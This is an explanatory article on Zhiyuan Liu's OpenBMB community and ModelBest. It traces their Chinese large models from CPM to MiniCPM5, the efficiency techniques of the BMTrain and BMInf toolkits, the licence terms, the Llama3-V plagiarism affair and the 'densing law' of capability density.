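# Zhiyuan Liu and OpenBMB: the case for open-source large models

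## How OpenBMB began, and how its toolkits cut the cost of large models (2020 to 2022)

Zhiyuan Liu (刘知远) is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on natural language processing. He is also co-founder and chief scientist of ModelBest (面壁智能), a Beijing company that builds language models small enough to run on phones, in cars and on other devices. OpenBMB, short for Open Lab for Big Model Base, is the open-source community around his research group. It began by writing software that made large models cheaper to train and run, and it now also publishes its own model family, MiniCPM.

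A large model, or "big model" in OpenBMB's early documents, is a neural network with billions of parameters, trained on large amounts of text or other data, that can be used for many tasks. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, even if the developer doesn't release the training data or code. Strictly, "open source" also requires a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the work, but Liu and most Chinese sources use the term for open-weight releases too.

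### The first Chinese models

Liu received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in 2011. By June 2023, his university biography listed more than 200 papers and the title of Young Scientist at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that backed much of the work described in this section. He later became a deputy director of Tsinghua's centre for large-model research, according to the university's *Tsinghua Launches Foundation Model Research Center*.

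In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples. Its training text was mostly English, and OpenAI did not publish the parameters. Zhengyan Zhang, Xu Han and colleagues in Liu's group gave these as their reasons for building a Chinese model, which they described in *CPM* (2020). They trained the model, which had 2.6 billion parameters, on 100 GB of Chinese text. To their knowledge it was the largest Chinese model of its kind, and they put the code and parameters online.

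Guoyang Zeng, a student in the laboratory who later co-founded ModelBest, described that year to the newspaper 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily) in *他们让汽车真正长出“大脑”* (2026). By his account, the group had no text collection of the right size, so it gathered its own. No machine room in China could support the training, so the students worked with Tsinghua's high-performance computing team on everything from racking the machines to tuning the network. They released the results openly so that more researchers could enter the field. Zeng was recalling these events six years later, in a friendly profile that gives him the leading part. The list of contributions in *CPM-2* (2021), the paper on the group's next model, gives him a smaller role. It credits Zeng and three others with preparing the training data, and Yuxian Gu and Zhengyan Zhang with the basic training framework.

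That next model came from Tsinghua and BAAI in June 2021. In *CPM-2*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2021) presented a Chinese-English model with 11 billion parameters and a version with 198 billion, which uses only some of its parameters for any given word. They opened by saying that the cost of very large models was becoming "unaffordable for most users and researchers". Training one took weeks on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic). Each adapted copy filled hundreds of gigabytes of storage, and even running the finished model usually took several GPUs.

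Their remedies anticipated the later toolkits. They trained the model in stages, first on Chinese and then on both languages, and built the 198-billion-parameter version from copies of the smaller one, so each stage built on the one before. To adapt the model to a task, they used prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short sequence of artificial "words" added to the input. For CPM-2, that meant training 100 such words of 4,096 numbers each, or 409,600 numbers instead of 11 billion. On most tasks the results came close to those of retraining the whole model, and GPU memory use fell by up to half. But prompt tuning did much worse on a search-ranking task, and it needed so many more steps that training took longer overall. The third remedy, a tool called InfMoE, ran models with tens of billions of parameters on a single GPU.

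The group again published all code and parameters. Zhang, Gu and colleagues could not compare CPM-2 with PanGu-α, the largest Chinese model of the day at 200 billion parameters, because its developers had not released those parameters. They instead compared it with mT5, an open multilingual model of similar size, and CPM-2 did better on most of their tests.

### Who founded OpenBMB, and when

OpenBMB's own pages give different accounts of who founded it. The *About Us* page in the documentation of its first toolkit names BAAI and Tsinghua University, and lists Liu as manager of a team of eight. On the code-hosting site GitHub, OpenBMB credits ModelBest and Tsinghua's language-processing laboratory. The press has repeated the second version, for example in Global Times' *Stanford AI project team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese model* (2024). OpenBMB's page on the model-sharing site Hugging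 Face now names no founders.

The dates support the first version. OpenBMB released its toolkit BMInf on 24 September 2021 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. *BMInf*, a May 2022 paper by the toolkit's developers (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2022), lists "OpenBMB Group" as an affiliation alongside Tsinghua and BAAI, and acknowledges funding from a national research programme and BAAI. ModelBest was not founded until August 2022, according to the technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi) in *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026). The founders marked its fourth anniversary with a staff letter in August 2026, which the same outlet covered in *李大海、刘知远等联创发全员信* (2026).

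So ModelBest cannot literally have founded OpenBMB, though the same people stood behind both. Beijing Youth Daily correctly reports that the founding team launched OpenBMB first and the company afterwards. Probably ModelBest replaced BAAI as institutional partner and OpenBMB rewrote its description to match. The exact day of OpenBMB's founding is still unclear, and the earliest dated event in the toolkits' change logs is the September 2021 release.

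ModelBest started with 6 million yuan of seed money from friends and an office of a little over 100 square metres. Its chief executive is Li Dahai, formerly chief technology officer of the question-and-answer site Zhihu. In August 2026 the company took the first formal step towards a stock-market listing, at a valuation above 20 billion yuan.

The aims changed along with the founders. At first OpenBMB wanted to speed up the training, tuning and running of models with more than ten billion parameters and to "lower the barriers to use them", and hoped to build an open-source community on that base. On later pages it wrote of foundation models and systems "towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The early documents also contain a first, practical argument for openness. OpenBMB's *Introduction* to BMInf promised that users could run large models on their own machines "without applying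 or accessing an online API", so they would not have to ask a company for access to its servers. Open parameters alone could not fulfil that promise, because a model that needs a rack of GPUs is of little use to someone with a single GPU.

### BMTrain: fitting the training into memory

Training takes the most memory, and Han and colleagues set out why. In the usual method the GPU calculates with 16-bit numbers while the software keeps a more exact 32-bit copy of every parameter. Each parameter then needs:

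- 2 bytes for its working value;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the correction that the latest batch of text calls for;
- 4 bytes for the exact copy;
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which the optimizer (the routine that applies the corrections) uses to set the size of each step.

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, 12 of which hold the exact copy and the two averages, together called the optimizer state. A model with ten billion parameters therefore needs 160 GB before it processes any text. A V100, the data-centre GPU in OpenBMB's tests, came with 16 or 32 GB.

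Adding GPUs does not help by itself. In ordinary data parallelism each GPU works on its own share of the text but holds the whole model, so eight of them hold eight copies. BMTrain, which OpenBMB's *Efficient Training for Big Models* dates to a first beta in February 2022 and a stable version in March, avoids the duplicates with a method named ZeRO, from Microsoft's DeepSpeed library. It works like this:

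1. Each of the eight GPUs permanently stores one eighth of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state.
2. When the calculation reaches a layer, the GPUs send each other their pieces of it. Each one briefly has the full layer, runs its own text through it and drops the borrowed pieces.
3. On the way back through the network, when the software works out the corrections, the GPUs assemble each layer once more.
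4. They add up their gradients, and each keeps only the sum for its own eighth and updates that eighth.

The 160 GB become 20 GB per GPU, but the GPUs now have to send each other parameters twice in every training step. BMTrain hides some of the communication time by fetching the next layer's parameters while the GPUs are still computing the current layer.

Twenty gigabytes is still too much for the smaller V100, and BMTrain has two more ways to save memory. One is offloading, which moves data from the GPU to the computer's far cheaper main memory. If the whole optimizer state moves there, only 4 bytes per parameter stay on the GPUs, or 5 GB on each of the eight, and main memory holds the other 120 GB. Updates become slower because gradients and new parameters must move between the two memories.

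The other saving is in the memory used for intermediate results, which the 16 bytes do not include. When a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W* to give *y = Wx*, the gradient for *W* is the gradient for *y* times the transpose of *x*. The software therefore has to keep *x* until the backward pass, and it has to do the same for every layer and every text in the batch. Recomputation, or checkpointing, keeps only some of these results and recalculates the rest when they are needed. With one checkpoint every *K* operations, the stored results shrink to roughly 1/*K*, but training needs one extra forward pass. Since a backward pass takes about twice the work of a forward pass, this adds about a third more arithmetic.

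A researcher whose program works on one GPU only needs to replace a few standard building blocks with BMTrain's versions and then start the program on many GPUs.

OpenBMB tested BMTrain on a 13-billion-parameter model with 32 V100s in four servers, against DeepSpeed combined with Megatron, Nvidia's library for splitting up large models. By the formula above, that model needs 208 GB, or 6.5 GB per GPU. With batches of 8, BMTrain processed 24.15 samples per second and the best rival set-up 22.85, a lead of 6 per cent. At batch sizes of 16 and 24 the lead was 24 and 21 per cent, and at 32 only BMTrain still fitted into memory. OpenBMB gives these speeds as samples per GPU, which cannot be right because a V100 would have to run at nearly eight times its peak speed. They are plausible as totals for all 32 GPUs, and BMTrain's percentage lead is the same either way. The test shows a useful gain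 over tools that already worked, but the developers ran it themselves and chose the rival's settings.

### BMInf: a ten-billion-parameter model on a gaming card

Many more laboratories want to use a large model than train one from scratch. Running a model doesn't require storing gradients or optimizer state, so a model with ten billion 16-bit parameters takes 20 GB of memory. That was still more than the graphics cards in ordinary computers could hold.

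BMInf first halves the memory needed by quantization, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values. If the weights in a layer run from −1 to 1, the software spaces 256 values evenly across that range, about 0.008 apart, and stores only the number of the value nearest each weight. Ten billion parameters then fit into 10 GB. BMInf does this to the weights of the linear layers, which hold nearly all the parameters, and keeps the data passing between layers at higher precision. It rounds each linear layer's input to 8 bits, multiplies it by the weights, and converts the result back. To reduce the loss of accuracy, Han and colleagues gave the model a little extra training in which it calculated with rounded weights, and discarded the exact weights only afterwards.

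Ten gigabytes is still too much for a GTX 1060, a gaming card with 6 GB of memory, so BMInf uses offloading again. The remaining weights stay in main memory, and BMInf copies them to the card as they are needed. To keep the card from sitting idle during copying, BMInf reserves two areas of the card's memory. While the card computes with the weights in one area, the next set loads into the other, and then the two swap roles.

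With these methods, the 11-billion-parameter CPM-2 ran on a computer with a GTX 1060 and 16 GB of main memory. The next table gives the speeds in tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, from the paper and OpenBMB's page for the toolkit.

| Graphics card | Reading input, BMInf | Writing output, BMInf | Writing output, existing tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTX 1060 | 718 | 4.4 | did not run |
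| GTX 1080Ti | 1,200 | 12 | did not run |
| GTX 2080Ti | 2,275 | 19 | no result |
| Tesla V100 | 2,966 | 20 | 3 |
| Tesla A100 | 4,365 | 26 | 7 |

At 4.4 tokens per second, a person can follow the text as it appears, but this is far too slow for a service with many users. Han and colleagues call the time for loading weights negligible, which is more plausible when the model is reading than when it is writing. A model reads its whole input in one pass, so each weight it loads serves many tokens at once. But it writes one token at a time, and on the 6 GB card some of the weights probably have to be loaded again for every token. The numbers in the last column are labeled Megatron and DeepSpeed in the paper but PyTorch, the general framework underneath both, on the toolkit's page, so it is unclear what they measure.

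BMInf could also adapt a model by prompt tuning. Han and colleagues tried this on two Chinese tests, one on matching classical poems (CCPM) and one on judging whether two questions mean the same thing (LCQMC).

| Method | V100s needed | CCPM accuracy | LCQMC accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining all parameters | 32 | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Prompt tuning, 16-bit | 16 | 90.9% | 88.4% |
| Prompt tuning with BMInf, 8-bit | 1 | 87.4% | 85.3% |

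The paper's most striking result is the reduction from sixteen GPUs to one, which could determine whether a university group ran an experiment at all. The summary figures somewhat overstate the gains. Han and colleagues claim to use less than a thirtieth of the GPU memory, but that compares 8-bit prompt tuning with full retraining, and a like-for-like comparison gives a factor of sixteen. They also claim a tenfold gain in speed, which is true per GPU (6.4 samples per second against 0.66). But sixteen GPUs at 0.66 process about 10.6 samples per second in total, so a group with sixteen GPUs would still have finished sooner by using them all.

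The 8-bit version also lost more than three percentage points on both tests. Earlier work on models with millions of parameters had found almost no loss from 8-bit storage. Han and colleagues suspected that rounding harms larger models more, and left the problem for later. Their only evidence of the quality of the compressed model's text was one sample, about ticket prices at Universal Studios Beijing.

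### Rival tools and upkeep

OpenBMB had strong, established competitors. Han and colleagues themselves considered DeepSpeed and Megatron the most efficient open-source tools for running large models, and the group had used techniques from both to train CPM-2. BMTrain's central idea came from DeepSpeed, which now offers three levels of splitting as well as offloading to main memory or disk, as Hugging Face's *DeepSpeed ZeRO* describes. OpenBMB added careful engineering, simpler code for the user and, with BMInf, attention to cheap hardware that the developers of the big libraries had not had in mind. The group also built companion tools for the two toolkits. These were OpenPrompt and OpenDelta for adapting models, ModelCenter for ready-made ones, and a compression tool that *BMCook* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) presented that December.

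In the summer of 2022, members of KEG, another Tsinghua laboratory, wrote that they were working with the BMInf team on ways to run their GLM-130B model on less equipment. They had just trained the model, which has 130 billion parameters, on 96 servers with eight GPUs each.

Both toolkits carry the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may still use and change them. Han and colleagues had promised "long-term maintenance" for BMInf, but its change log stops at version 2.0.0 of 31 July 2022, the month before ModelBest was founded, with a note that examples for CPM and CPM-2 will follow soon. BMTrain's log continues until version 1.0.0 of February 2024, which added a way to split single layers across several GPUs. The group had already used Megatron's method to do this when it trained CPM-2 in 2021.

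## What OpenBMB has released, and on what terms (2022 to 2026)

With its toolkits in place, OpenBMB trained its own model in public. It published the plan, named CPM-Live, on 25 May 2022, and four days later began training a Chinese model with 10 billion parameters. Under the schedule in *CPM-Live*, the team would show its training measurements in real time, post a log daily, respond to comments weekly and release unfinished versions during training. Anyone could propose changes to the architecture, training method or data, and OpenBMB promised to adopt proposals that won support and proved practical.

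OpenBMB had expected the training to take five months, but it finished the model, CPM-Ant, in 68 days at a cost of 430,000 yuan. It adapted CPM-Ant to a set of Chinese language tests by training only 6.3 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the total. On three of the six tasks, CPM-Ant beat both CPM-2 and Yuan 1.0, a Chinese model with 245 billion parameters, although the developers of those models had retrained every parameter. OpenBMB also cut CPM-Ant down to 7 billion, 3 billion, 1 billion and 300 million parameters for weaker computers, and its predictions got worse at each step. *CPM-Live* came with the code, the logs and all these versions, but only a sample of the training text, so outsiders could follow the training closely but could not repeat it.

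A Chinese-English version, CPM-Ant+, followed in October 2022, and CPM-Bee in May 2023. CPM-Bee also had 10 billion parameters, with smaller versions of 5, 2 and 1 billion. In its model description, *CPM-Bee*, OpenBMB calls the model "fully open-source" and commercially usable.

### The turn to small models

CPM-Bee was the last of OpenBMB's language models in this line. Guoyang Zeng told Beijing Youth Daily in 2026 that ModelBest changed direction because its cloud models, which customers reach over the internet, used up a lot of money and the company had no clear way of earning from them. In the second half of 2023, he said, it turned to models that run on the user's own device, when few people had a firm idea of what such a model should be.

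According to Zeng, the first successful one was almost an accident. While developing its fourth generation of models, the team trained a lightweight model as a trial, and it outperformed some foreign models several times its size. The team decided to release it as MiniCPM, nicknamed 小钢炮 ("little steel cannon").

In their August 2026 letter, which 智东西 printed in full, the founders said they had chosen efficiency over size because they saw before the rest of the industry that models were becoming more capable per parameter. Zeng's account is easier to believe because it flatters the company less. It also fits the dates better, since the group proposed its law of rising capability density only in 2024, after it had made that choice.

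### The first MiniCPM

OpenBMB released the first MiniCPM on 1 February 2024. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) describes two models, with 1.2 and 2.4 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table, which turns each token into numbers.

Training a model requires many settings that nobody can calculate in advance, and a wrong choice wastes the whole run. Hu and colleagues tested settings on much smaller models first, and compared this to testing an aircraft in a wind tunnel. To choose the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each correction, they trained models of 9, 30 and 170 million parameters with six batch sizes each. The best size, in tokens, followed the formula

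*B* = 1.21 × 10⁹ / *L*^6.24

where *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. At a loss of 3 this gives about 1.3 million tokens, and at 2.5 about 4 million, so a better model calls for larger batches. They also tested the learning rate, which sets how large each correction is. With a method for scaling the network's internal values, the best base rate stayed near 0.01 from 40 million to 500 million parameters, and a check at 2.1 billion confirmed it.

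Their other contribution was a new schedule for changing the learning rate during training. Most developers lowered it along a cosine curve. In the group's tests this worked best only when the curve ended exactly where training did, so developers had to fix the length of the run at the start. The new schedule, warmup-stable-decay, has three phases. If η is the highest rate, *s* the current step, *W* the end of the warm-up and *T* the start of the decay, then:

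- up to step *W*, the rate climbs as (*s*/*W*) × η;
- from *W* to *T*, it stays at η;
- after *T*, it falls as *f*(*s* − *T*) × η, where *f* is a decreasing function with values of at most 1.

The loss drops sharply in the last phase, the decay, which needs only about 10 per cent of the training text, though 2.5 per cent was too little. Developers can therefore save the model before the decay, finish training a copy and test it, then go back to the saved version and continue with more text.

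This reduced the computation needed to study what happens when a small model trains for much longer than usual. A model with 36 million parameters matched one with 170 million after about four times as much training computation, and it needed about a fifth of the computation per use. Training happens once, but every use takes computation, so a widely used small model can save more computation than its longer training added. The smaller size matters even more on a phone, where the larger model may not fit.

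Hu and colleagues reported that MiniCPM performed about as well as models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, such as Mistral-7B and Llama-13B. According to the change log in OpenBMB's *MiniCPM* repository, the 2.4-billion-parameter model also beats Falcon-40B overall. MiniCPM's clearest advantages over Mistral-7B were in Chinese, mathematics and programming. The comparison favoured MiniCPM somewhat, because the Western models were trained mostly on English text and several dated from 2023. Even so, a much smaller model had matched them within about a year.

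### The models of 2025 and 2026

MiniCPM4, released in June 2025, comes in versions with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. According to the MiniCPM Team's *MiniCPM4* (2025), the larger version matched Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, after training on 22 per cent as much text. It also processed 128,000-token documents about seven times as fast as Qwen3-8B on small computers built into devices.

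The speed comes largely from a change to attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones. In ordinary attention, the work per token grows with the length of the text. MiniCPM4 divides the earlier text into blocks and compares each token only with the most relevant blocks, the beginning of the text and the most recent passage. By default, its successor MiniCPM4.1 uses 64 relevant blocks of 64 tokens each, one opening block and the latest 2,048 tokens. That is at most about 6,200 tokens, less than 5 per cent of a 128,000-token document. The model uses ordinary attention for texts shorter than 8,192 tokens, so the method doesn't speed up short chats.

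*MiniCPM-V 4.5* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this efficiency to images and video. Six seconds of video at two frames per second take up 1,536 tokens in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and 3,072 in InternVL3, another open model. MiniCPM-V 4.5 uses 128 because it compresses neighbouring frames, which show nearly the same thing, together. On a standard video test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest among models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and took 8.7 per cent of the time Qwen2.5-VL 7B needed. It also beat GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, on a collection of image tests, though OpenAI had released GPT-5 the month before.

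In May 2026, OpenBMB returned to very small language models with MiniCPM5-1B, which has 1.08 billion parameters. It averaged 42.57 points on OpenBMB's tests, against 35.61 for the best rival of similar size, though two of the three named rivals were smaller, at 0.6 and 0.8 billion parameters. In its write-up, *MiniCPM5-1B*, OpenBMB credits much of the result to the last stage of training. The team first trained specialist models for mathematics, programming, writing and other areas, then taught one model to imitate them all. This stage added an average of 16 points on mathematics, programming and following instructions.

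MiniCPM5-2B followed on 8 September. It has 2.5 billion parameters, or 2 billion without the embedding table. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-2B* reports an average of 53.9 over 34 tests, compared with 51.1 for Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5-4B and 33.2 for the next-best model in its size class. OpenBMB ran most of these tests itself. On the six where the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored both models, MiniCPM5-2B averages 32.3 and Qwen3.5-4B 32.8, so the lead over the larger model depends on the choice of tests. The lead over models of its own size is much firmer. Artificial Analysis also ranked it first among open models below 4 billion parameters, according to 智东西's *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026).

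In July 2026 ModelBest entered robotics with two MiniCPM-Robot models. RobotManip, with 1.5 billion parameters, turns camera images and instructions into movements and can remember the last minute. 智东西 reported that it performs like models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In ModelBest's test, it took 120 milliseconds to choose a movement, against 234 for π0.5, a leading robot model, but the test used an H100, a data-centre GPU, rather than a robot's onboard computer. RobotTrack, built with Nanjing University, was tested more realistically, on a robot dog's own computer without a network connection. It followed people or objects with a delay of about 180 milliseconds. OpenBMB also uses other companies' open weights. RobotManip's base model, MiniCPM-V 4.6, combines an open language model from Alibaba with an open image encoder from Google, according to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V 4.6*.

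At the robot launch, Liu told reporters that "mixture of experts" designs made little sense on devices. These models save computation by using only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, but all the sub-networks take up memory, which is expensive. Three months later ModelBest released a mixture-of-experts model, MiniCPM-V 4.7. It has 35 billion parameters, uses 3 billion at a time and runs in about 3 GB of memory, according to National Business Daily in *面壁智能发布新一代端侧多模态大模型* (2026).

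The newest model, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, came out on 4 December 2026 and uses 2.5 billion of its 15 billion parameters at a time. *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026), an article from the WeChat channel AI信息Gap, describes how it fits on a phone. The software loads sub-networks only when the model needs them, much as BMInf did with weights in 2021, and also predicts which ones the next layer will use. The model uses about 3 GB of memory and generates 30 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max.

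It also scored 32 of 42 points on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, three above the gold-medal line. Two mathematicians marked the proofs. The model used extra computation to write, check and revise each proof, so the phone's normal speed is little help in estimating how long such an answer takes.

### What others can reuse

Besides models, OpenBMB has published UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers for training models, and tools for building AI agents, including ToolBench and AgentVerse. The main model releases differ most in how much of their training data OpenBMB released with them.

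| Release | Weights and software | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPM-Ant (2022) | weights, code, training logs | a sample |
| CPM-Bee (2023) | weights in four sizes, code | no full set |
| First MiniCPM (2024) | weights, code, detailed method | no full set |
| MiniCPM4 (2025) | weights, software for running it | filtered web text |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 (2025) | weights, code, detailed method | no full set |
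| MiniCPM5-1B (May 2026) | weights from three training stages | web and mathematics text, fine-tuning examples |
| MiniCPM-Robot (July 2026) | weights, code | none listed at launch |
| MiniCPM5-2B (September 2026) | weights from four stages, training framework | web, mathematics and program text, examples for later stages |

MiniCPM5-2B is the most open of these. Its data includes 500,000 examples of agent tasks and more than 80,000 problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. Another laboratory could study how each stage of training changed the model or rebuild much of the training process, though it would still need the computing power.

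### The licences

OpenBMB's early licences were much more restrictive than its talk of openness suggested. It generally released code under Apache 2.0 but licensed the weights separately. Under its General Model License, it opened the weights fully to academic research but told commercial users to ask ModelBest for written authorization. It relaxed this for MiniCPM, allowing free commercial use once users had completed a registration questionnaire.

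OpenBMB's *MiniCPM Model Community License Agreement* is dated 5 June 2024, the same week a Stanford student team apologized for copying a MiniCPM model. It allowed free commercial use by companies that ran the model on at most 5,000 devices or had an application with fewer than a million daily users. These companies still had to apply, and larger ones needed individual permission, which OpenBMB could refuse. The license required users to display "Built with 面壁MiniCPM" and include "MiniCPM" in the name of any derived model. Users could not use the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model.

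The licence also had an appendix banning eleven uses, including "any military purposes" and "exploiting, harming, or attempting to exploit or harm minors in any way". It also banned unlawful use, harmful false information, harassment, misuse of personal data, discrimination, and fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Licensees had to hold their own users to the same rules. The list did not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, so these fell only under the general bans on unlawful and military use.

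By the strict definition, the MiniCPM models under this licence were open-weight releases with conditions rather than open source, because businesses needed permission to use them. The bans on military use and on improving rival models would have disqualified them even without the commercial limits. CPM-Ant came closer to open source, as OpenBMB described its licence as open and allowing commercial use, but the missing training text limited what others could study.

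By May 2026, OpenBMB's main repository listed its MiniCPM models, including MiniCPM5-1B, under Apache 2.0, and MiniCPM5-2B has the same licence. Anyone may now use, change, share and sell them, even in competing products. MiniCPM5-1B and 2B are released under a licence that meets the strict definition of open source, and with enough published data for people to study them properly.

The change also removed the appendix, because Apache 2.0 does not restrict how people use the work. OpenBMB instead added a notice to the description of MiniCPM5-2B: "deliberate jailbreaking, injection attacks, or inducing harmful output is prohibited". Jailbreaking means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The notice is odd because the licence has no such condition, and it probably has little legal force. Read literally, it would also forbid researchers from testing whether the safeguards work.

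### Fifty million downloads

ModelBest counted 38 million downloads of MiniCPM models by 30 June 2026 and more than 50 million by late August. The company has not broken these totals down by model or website. If it counted both totals the same way, the models were downloaded about 6 million times a month over the summer. The Hugging Face page for MiniCPM5-1B has shown about 99,000 downloads in a month, so most of the growth must have come from other models, other sites or both.

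The download totals suggest wide interest, but they don't measure the number of users. One company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times, and a student may download a model and never run it. The totals also exclude some use, since people can share the weights or build them into a product that reaches many customers after a single download.

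## Liu's argument for open models and for China's part in them (2024 to 2026)

In May 2024 three people who had downloaded an OpenBMB model presented it as their own. Liu responded by explaining publicly why he thinks AI needs open models and what he expects of people who use them.

### The Llama3-V affair

Siddharth Sharma, Aksh Garg and Mustafa Aljadery announced Llama3-V, a model for images and text, on 29 May. Sharma and Garg were computer science students at Stanford University, and Aljadery, who wrote the code, came from the University of Southern California. According to the technology site TechNode, they claimed that 500 dollars was enough to train a model better than OpenAI's GPT-4V.

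Social media users soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from ModelBest and Tsinghua. The two models had the same structure and configuration file, and their code differed mainly in a few variable names. They also shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), including special symbols that the Chinese team had just invented. Borrowing published code could explain all of these similarities.

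The models' shared ability to read Tsinghua's collection of bamboo slips was much harder to explain. Scribes wrote these texts in ink between 475 and 221 BC, and both models made the same mistakes when reading them. ModelBest's team had spent months scanning and labelling the characters one by one and had not published the data, so Llama3-V almost certainly got the ability from MiniCPM's weights.

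Sharma and Garg apologized on 3 June and withdrew the model. Zhu and Zhao (2024) reported in *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model* that the two said they had only promoted Aljadery's work, and that he had not answered when they asked for the training code. They admitted that they had not checked the work, but did not admit to copying anything themselves. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said he knew nothing of the project and praised the open-source work around Tsinghua's language group.

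Liu told the business news outlet Yicai that AI could not develop without worldwide sharing of algorithms, data and models. He pointed out that MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 was built on Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta. In his view, the Llama3-V team had damaged the basis for such sharing, which is keeping to licences, trusting other contributors and respecting earlier work. He said that two of the team's three members were undergraduates with a long way ahead of them, and that it would be to their credit if they admitted the mistake and corrected it.

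So Liu did not object to anyone building on his group's model, as long as they acknowledged it. At a Beijing conference on 14 June, ModelBest's chief executive, Li Dahai, argued that the affair showed the value of open source, because members of the community had found and exposed the copying (Global Times, *Chinese CEO responds following plagiarism by Stanford AI team*, 2024). His argument is only partly convincing, because nobody could have copied the weights if they had been closed, and the strongest evidence came from data that ModelBest had not released. If ModelBest had published the bamboo-slip data, the other team could have said that it had trained on them too.

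On the same occasion, Liu said that Chinese teams had won international attention by steadily releasing open models, and named ChatGLM, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and his own group. He said this seven months before DeepSeek's R1 model made that company famous. He added that China still trailed top projects such as OpenAI's Sora and GPT-4, but within a decade had gone from a "nobody" to a key driver of innovation.

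### Starting from the front

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Liu told 智东西 and other reporters that open source "should be the faith that flows in AI's blood". He argued that the field has moved so fast because openness lets people everywhere start immediately from the most advanced work and build on it.

Chinese and American developers now build on each other's open models. MiniCPM drew on Llama 3 in 2024. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling. The technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported in *沿用DeepSeek架构，美国大模型开始抄中国作业* that Inkling largely follows the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, and that part of its later training used data generated by open models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.5. This saved Thinking Machines work, but Inkling still did worse than Kimi and another Chinese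 model, GLM, on several tests, and cost more to use.

"The front" also needs qualifying, because in the same conversation Liu chose two closed models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as his standard for the best AI of 2026. Open releases let everyone start from the best open work, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than he described.

Liu then argued that robotics would depend on open source because robots have many different bodies. ModelBest wants to supply the "brain" for humanoids, robot dogs, mechanical arms and hands, and someone has to adapt the model to each. A manufacturer can do that far more thoroughly if it has the weights than if it can only reach the model through a company's server. But ModelBest could also give the weights to chosen manufacturers under contract, so public release matters most to people no company would bother to negotiate with.

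Tiezhen Wang, who promoted open models in the Asia-Pacific region for Hugging Face until May 2026, worked with those people. In DeepTech's interview *对话前Hugging Face王铁震* (2026), he said that open work is much harder to use in robotics than in software, because a robot needs an expensive body and often a team of mechanical engineers. He and colleagues therefore developed robot arms that anyone can 3D-print, which now sell in China for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan. Wang's experience supports Liu's point about access but also suggests that cheap hardware matters at least as much as open weights.

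### Capability density

Free weights help only those who can run them, as OpenBMB's early toolkits had already recognized. Liu's answer since 2024 has been that the same ability fits into ever smaller models. The measure behind this is capability density, which Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), with Liu among them, introduced in *Densing Law of LLMs*:

*ρ* = *N̂*(*S*) / *N*

Here *N* is a model's parameter count, *S* is its test score, and *N̂*(*S*) is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score. A 3-billion-parameter model that scores the same as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

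To find *N̂*, Xiao and colleagues trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted the formula

*L* = *aN*^(−*α*) + *bD*^(−*β*)

where *L* is the loss on the correct answers, *D* is the amount of training text, and *a*, *b*, *α* and *β* come from the fit. Models this small mostly guess on real tests. The group therefore used stronger MiniCPM models to fit a second, S-shaped curve that links loss to test scores. For any other model, they read the two curves backwards, from score to loss and from loss to parameters, with *D* fixed at one trillion tokens.

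They applied this to 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama, of February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The highest density at any date followed

ln *ρ*max = *At* + *B*

with *t* in days and *A* about 0.007. Density therefore doubled every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

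Over a year, doubling every 3.5 months multiplies density by 2^(12/3.5), or about 10.8. For a model with 70 billion parameters that would mean:

| Months later | Parameters for the same score | Memory at 4 bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70 billion | 35 GB |
| 3.5 | 35 billion | 17.5 GB |
| 7 | 17.5 billion | 8.8 GB |
| 10.5 | 8.8 billion | 4.4 GB |
| 12 | 6.5 billion | 3.3 GB |

A model that once needed a server would fit on a good phone. As a real example, Xiao and colleagues compare Mistral-7B, released in September 2023, with the first MiniCPM, which matched it four months later with 2.4 billion parameters. That is somewhat better than the trend, which predicts about 3.1 billion for that date. Because both models were used to derive the trend, the comparison is an illustration of the law and not an independent test.

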